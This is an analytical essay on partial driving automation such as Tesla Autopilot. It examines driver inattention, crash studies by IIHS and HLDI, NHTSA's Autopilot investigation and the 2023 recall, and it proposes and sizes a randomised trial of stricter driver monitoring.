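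In general, if the automation fails *f* times per mile and the driver misses a share *m* of those failures, the rate of unhandled failures is *fm* per mile. This rate falls whenever *f* shrinks by a larger factor than *m* grows. The table shows variations on the example, using invented numbers per 100,000 miles.

| Case | Failures needing a human | Share missed | Unhandled failures |
|---|---|---|---|
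| Original example | 100 → 10 | 10% → 50% | 10 → 5 |
| Automation improves only threefold | 100 → 33 | 10% → 50% | 10 → 17 |
| Careful driver relaxes | 100 → 10 | 2% → 50% | 2 → 5 |
| Driver was already inattentive | 100 → 10 | 50% → 50% | 50 → 5 |
| Better monitoring limits the decline | 100 → 10 | 10% → 20% | 10 → 2 |

Better automation can therefore help one driver and harm another. People who barely supervised before get almost the full benefit, since their supervision can't get much worse. Careful drivers have the most to lose because their supervision can decline the most. Average safety across all owners could improve even as many careful drivers became less safe.

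Drivers can't miss more than 100% of failures, so a large enough improvement in the automation lowers the rate of missed failures even if everyone stops watching. The automation has to improve by more than a factor of 1/*m*, where *m* is the share of failures that drivers missed at the start. If they missed 28%, the crash rate on Volvo's test track, slightly less than a fourfold improvement would be enough. If they missed one in a thousand, which is compatible with the MIT group's finding of no misses among its Tesla drivers, the automation would have to improve a thousandfold. The two studies measured very different situations, so they put almost no limits on the starting value of *m*.

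Harm also does not necessarily fall when fewer failures go unhandled. Engineers may fix the easy failures first, leaving those that develop fastest or at the highest speeds. If the remaining failures did twice as much damage on average, the original example would show no improvement. A sleeping driver makes this worse, because a driver who is asleep will not brake before the impact, as one who reacts late might.

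If owners drove twice as many miles with the improved system, the total number of unhandled failures in the original example would return to 10. Whether that is worse depends on what the extra miles replace. Replacing manual driving could reduce crashes if automation is safer than the same person driving by hand. But trips that people would otherwise have postponed because they were tired add new risk, which is another reason to worry about Tesla's drowsiness message.

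Monitoring is still useful when automation improves, as the last row of the table shows. With the improved car, holding the share of missed failures to 20% instead of 50% prevents 3 of the 5 unhandled failures. But each alert becomes less likely to matter. At the alert rate in the Autopilot study, a driver would get about 320 alerts for each failure if the car failed once in 1,000 miles, and about 3,200 if it failed once in 10,000. Owners will find those alerts harder to take seriously, and carmakers will be more tempted to relax them.

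## What crash records show and what study would decide the question

Owners may put up with frequent alerts if the alerts prevent crashes. Crash records ought to show whether they do, but most published research instead compares the crash rates of cars with and without partial automation.

### No evidence of a benefit

When IIHS (2024) announced its main study on this question, Harkey compared partial automation to conveniences such as power windows and heated seats. In *Convenience or safety system*, Cicchino (2024) studied Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. She compared cars with partial automation to cars with only crash-prevention systems, such as automatic emergency braking. She used police reports of crashes in 17 states and estimated mileage from odometer readings.

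The table shows her rate ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A ratio of 0.74 means the cars with partial automation had 26% fewer crashes per mile.

| Cars and crash type | Highways | Roads with limits up to 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, rear-end | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Nissan, lane departure | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
| BMW, lane departure | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

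The Nissans with partial automation had about a quarter fewer crashes on highways. Something else about these cars or their owners probably explains much of that difference, because the cars also had fewer crashes on slow roads, where drivers rarely use the system. Better headlights are one possible explanation, since the difference in lane-departure crashes on highways was larger in the dark than in daylight.

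This weakens the evidence for a benefit but does not rule one out. To allow for whatever made these Nissans safer everywhere, we can divide the highway ratio by the slow-road ratio. For rear-end crashes the result is 1.3, which would mean that the automation increased crashes. But if the two estimates are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 2.0, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest benefit to a doubling of the crash rate. The calculation may also make the automation look worse than it is, because Cicchino knew each car's total mileage but not how much of it was on highways. People who buy partial automation may drive more on highways, and so have more crashes there.

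She also didn't know when drivers had the automation on. An earlier study that she cites found that Volvo drivers used Pilot Assist for 8% to 20% of their highway miles on average, depending on the version. If the BMW owners used their automation for 15% of their highway miles and it halved the crash rate while it was on, the ratio for all highway driving would be about 0.93. If it instead doubled the crash rate, the ratio would be 1.15. Both figures lie inside the interval for the BMWs, so the study could not have distinguished a system that halved the crash rate from one that doubled it.

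Insurance claims show similar results. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which works with IIHS, found in 2021 that Nissans with automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and that partial automation brought no further reduction. For BMWs, emergency braking cut these claims by 13%, and cars that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer. Adding lane centering made no further difference. Even the benefit of cruise control is doubtful, because Cicchino later found that BMWs with adaptive cruise control also had more capable emergency braking.

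An earlier HLDI bulletin had concluded from the first Nissan insurance claims that partial automation was preventing crashes. The later analyses show how easily the effect of one feature can be attributed to another in the same package.

Research on other makes is just as inconclusive. Leslie and colleagues, whom Cicchino cites, found no meaningful difference in highway crash risk between GM cars with and without Super Cruise. LeBlanc and colleagues found that hard braking was less common with Super Cruise on than in manual driving under similar conditions. This is encouraging, but many crashes with partial automation involve no braking. Goodall adjusted Tesla's published crash rates for the amount of highway driving and found a smaller gap between driving with and without Autopilot than Tesla had reported.

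IIHS is therefore right that there is no good evidence of a benefit, but these studies are too imprecise to be good evidence against one. The studies suggest that any benefit to overall road safety is limited. Only 6% of police-reported crashes in the United States in 2021 were rear-end or unintended lane-departure crashes on interstates. If drivers used partial automation for half of their interstate miles, it could prevent at most 3% of all crashes, and emergency braking already prevents some of those.

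The cars in Cicchino's study were also early designs that required hands on the wheel, so her results cannot show how much a good driver-monitoring camera would help.

### The Autopilot investigation

NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot came closer to addressing driver monitoring. The agency opened it in August 2021 after 11 incidents involving Teslas on Autopilot and stationary emergency vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. They set aside 377 because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully on, Autopilot was unrelated to the crash, or the evidence was unclear.

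In 211 of the remaining 579 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, killing 14 people in total. In another 145, the car lost grip, usually on a wet road. In 111, the driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering by accident. The other 112 mostly involved the test version of Full Self-Driving.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard.

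| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In over half of these crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to respond. Among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. NHTSA concluded that the drivers were not sufficiently engaged, even though they had met Tesla's own monitoring criteria.

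That last finding strongly supports better monitoring, because it shows that a driver could meet the monitor's requirements while failing at the task. But the figures don't measure how often drivers fail. Someone who brakes early usually avoids the crash and never enters the sample, so the 82% is not the share of Autopilot drivers who miss hazards. Drivers without automation also hit things they could have seen.

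The summary also omits where the drivers were looking. Some may have been reading their phones, while others may have watched the hazard and waited for the car to act, as many of Victor's drivers did.

The accidental switch-offs need a different remedy. In these cars, turning the wheel hard enough cancelled the automatic steering but left the cruise control on. NHTSA examined 55 such crashes in detail, and 43 of them happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering. Other manufacturers' systems paused lane centering and then resumed it. That design might have prevented some of these crashes without any change to the driver monitor. These crashes are some of the best real-world evidence for cooperative steering, though they involved confusion about who was steering more than lost vigilance.

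### The recall as a test of monitoring

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States with Autopilot, and accepted that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. According to the recall filing, as quoted by Teslarati, Tesla would make visual alerts more prominent, make automatic steering simpler to switch on and off, and add extra checks when it was used on roads it was not designed for. Drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were paying attention would eventually lose access to automatic steering. The exact changes depended on the car's hardware.

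Tesla delivered the recall remedy as a software update, so the cars and their owners stayed the same. This makes the recall the closest thing so far to a before-and-after test of stricter monitoring on the road.

The early signs were poor. In April 2024, NHTSA closed the original investigation and opened another into whether the remedy worked. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in updated cars, each matching one of the three main crash types from the first investigation. It also notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse that part.

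NHTSA also tested updated cars. With the cabin camera obscured, it found no difference in when the alerts began before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). That is a serious weakness, but it does not show that the update failed when the camera had a clear view of the driver.

The 20 crashes are weak evidence of whether the remedy worked. In the year to August 2023, NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the three main types, or about 17 a month. The 20 crashes happened in the four and a half months after the recall, which is fewer than five a month. It would be unsafe to conclude that crashes fell by more than 70%, because NHTSA was listing crashes that had come to its attention, not making a complete count, and many cars did not have the update for the whole period. Nobody outside Tesla knows how many miles the updated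 cars covered on Autopilot. Tesla also released other updates at around the same time, so even a real fall would not show which change caused it.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 cars with the remedy, nearly 99% of the total, so the cars without it no longer make a useful comparison group. NHTSA does not appear to have announced an outcome of its inquiry into the remedy.

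In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its separate investigation of Full Self-Driving in poor visibility to an engineering analysis, a stage that often precedes a recall, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that in the nine crashes NHTSA has examined, the car did not detect the poor visibility or warn the driver until just before impact. Tesla told NHTSA that a software update would have affected about a third of these crashes.

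### Why American crash reports give no rates

Since July 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report serious crashes in which partial automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. A crash qualifies if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, involves a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, sets off an airbag or requires a tow truck.

By December 2025 Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, according to NTSB's report on the BlueCruise crashes. The next highest manufacturer had reported 99, and Ford 35. These numbers partly reflect how the companies find out about crashes. Many Teslas automatically send crash data to the company, and 83% of Tesla's reports came from this data. Ford's system did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed, and the company learned of one of the fatal BlueCruise crashes from an online forum.

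Automatic reporting can't explain the whole difference. Without automatically generated reports, Tesla would still have about 415 reports, more than four times the next manufacturer's total, and its share would fall from 85% to a little over half. Its owners may use the automation more, or its cars may crash more often when the automation is on. The reports can't be used to tell these explanations apart because they don't include exposure, the number of miles driven with the automation on. If Tesla owners drove 25 times as many automated miles as customers of the manufacturer with 99 reports, the two companies would have roughly the same rate of reported crashes per automated mile.

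Tesla's own crash count is incomplete too. The company mostly receives data from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes, according to NHTSA. A damaged antenna or a poor mobile signal can also prevent the car from reporting. Tesla's published safety figures generally count only crashes that set off these devices, so they leave out most police-reported crashes.

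Outsiders can't easily fill the gaps because the public versions of the reports are often heavily redacted. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) identified three more fatal crashes from NHTSA filings in November 2026 and raised the same problem.

NTSB asked NHTSA in 2017 to make manufacturers report the miles driven with automation on, as well as the crashes. NHTSA has not done so. In 2025 it dropped a plan to consider requiring crash recorders to store data about partial automation. The European Union requires recorders in new cars to store the state of the car's safety systems before a crash. This should help investigators reconstruct individual crashes, but they would still need mileage data to calculate a crash rate.

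### A trial that could decide it

A randomised trial would avoid most of these problems. Researchers would randomly assign cars of the same model, with the same version of the automation, to one of two monitoring rules. The control group would keep the rule the cars are already sold with. The other group would get the strictest rule that advocates of monitoring consider practical, such as a camera system that adds up recent glances, alerts within a few seconds and locks out drivers who keep looking away.

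The trial should last at least six months, since the Volvo drivers' behaviour changed within weeks. Both groups would have to receive any update to the automation at the same time. The cars would log their miles by driving mode, road type and time of day. The people judging the crashes would not know which rule each car had.

Comparing crash rates between two groups would show whether stricter monitoring helps, but not whether it makes partial automation as safe as driving without it. The trial therefore needs a third group of similar people who drive the same cars on the same roads, with the same emergency braking but no lane centering.

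A strict monitor may lead careless drivers to stop using the automation. The remaining automated miles would then look safer even if the monitor had improved nobody's attention. Researchers should therefore compare all highway crashes in each group, including those in manual driving, as well as crashes with the automation on. The broader comparison reduces this bias but is much less likely to detect a real effect of the monitor.

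### How large it would have to be

The size of the trial depends on how many crashes it needs to observe. If both groups drive the same number of miles, and crashes are independent, the number needed in the control group is approximately

*E* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 1/*R*) / (ln *R*)²

where *R* is the crash rate under the stricter rule divided by the rate under the existing one. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For a 20% reduction, *R* is 0.8 and *E* is about 355. The group with stricter monitoring would have about 284 crashes.

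The table converts this into miles, assuming 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles and 1.9 police-reported crashes per million, which are round figures for ordinary driving. Interstates carried 26% of American traffic in 2021 but had 10% of the crashes, according to Cicchino, so the crash rate there would be about 0.73 per million miles. The last row also assumes airbags deploy in 18% of interstate crashes. The final column assumes a million cars in each group, each driving 4,000 miles a year with the automation on.

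| Outcome | Miles needed per group | Time with a million cars per group |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, all roads | 30 billion | 7 years |
| Police-reported crashes, all roads | 190 million | 17 days |
| Police-reported crashes, interstates | 490 million | 6 weeks |
| Interstate crashes with airbag deployment | 2.7 billion | 8 months |

Deaths are too rare to be a practical outcome for a study to measure. Police-reported crashes on interstates are the most realistic choice, since drivers use partial automation mainly on highways. A university with 10,000 cars per group would need about 12 years to observe enough of these crashes, whereas a large carmaker could observe enough within months.

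The Autopilot recall could have been such a trial. Tesla could have sent the update to a randomly chosen half of the roughly two million cars first and compared the groups' crashes for six weeks, provided that someone matched the cars to police reports. If Tesla had relied on airbag data, the comparison would have taken about eight months. Withholding a safety fix from a million owners for eight months is hard to justify, but a six-week delay may be acceptable when nobody knows whether the fix works.

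These figures depend heavily on the size of the effect. If stricter monitoring halved crashes, 49 crashes in the control group would be enough, which would take about 67 million interstate miles. The trial would need far more crashes if researchers counted all highway driving, including miles driven with the automation off. Super Cruise users averaged 40% of their driving with the automation on, on roads where the system worked. At that share, if crash rates are otherwise similar in the two modes, a 20% reduction with the automation on becomes an 8% reduction overall, and the trial would need about 2,360 crashes in the control group.

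Testing drivers with staged hazards would require far fewer people. After several months of ordinary use, some drivers in the trial could come to a test track and meet an unexpected obstacle that the car does not handle. If 28% of the control group hit it, as in Victor's experiments, about 130 drivers per group would be enough to detect a halving of that rate, and about 940 to detect a 20% reduction. The setting would be as artificial as Victor's, but researchers could film drivers' eyes and hands, which could show why a monitor had or had not worked.

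### Results that would count against each view

People who see driver monitoring as a solvable engineering problem should expect the stricter rule to reduce crashes. If drivers looked at the road more but crashed just as often, that would count against their view. With 355 crashes in each group, the 95% interval would run from about 14% fewer crashes to 16% more, which would rule out the 20% reduction and be evidence of little or no benefit. The case against their view would be stronger still if most drivers who crashed under the stricter rule had been looking straight ahead. Advocates of the engineering view could reply that a better monitor would have worked, so they should agree on the rule before the trial begins.

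It would seriously weaken the critics' case if, throughout the trial, drivers with the stricter monitor crashed no more often than the group without lane centering. It would weaken their case further if these drivers also avoided the staged obstacle as often as people driving by hand. Critics might object that the automation had failed too often for drivers to become complacent, so the cars should log how often drivers had to intervene, and researchers should repeat the trial with a more reliable version.

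The trial would need another group to test whether changing the driver's role helps. Drivers in this group would have to do some of the steering or periodically take over for a few minutes. The argument for changing the role would be weaker if this group did no better than the group with strict monitoring, or if most drivers responded by leaving the automation off.

A mixed result is quite possible. Stricter monitoring might cut crashes by 20% compared with the existing rule and still leave more crashes than driving by hand. Regulators would then have good reason to require it, but it would fail the test of making automated driving at least as safe as the same drivers are without the automation.

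NTSB mentions that NHTSA is studying how well driver monitors eliminate distraction, and Cicchino calls for studies that record when owners use the automation. Neither is a plan for a randomised trial with crashes as the outcome. NHTSA could make such a trial easier by requiring manufacturers to report automated miles, as NTSB asked in 2017. Carmakers that can update their cars remotely could start one sooner, but they have little commercial reason to run a trial that might show that their current monitor is inadequate.
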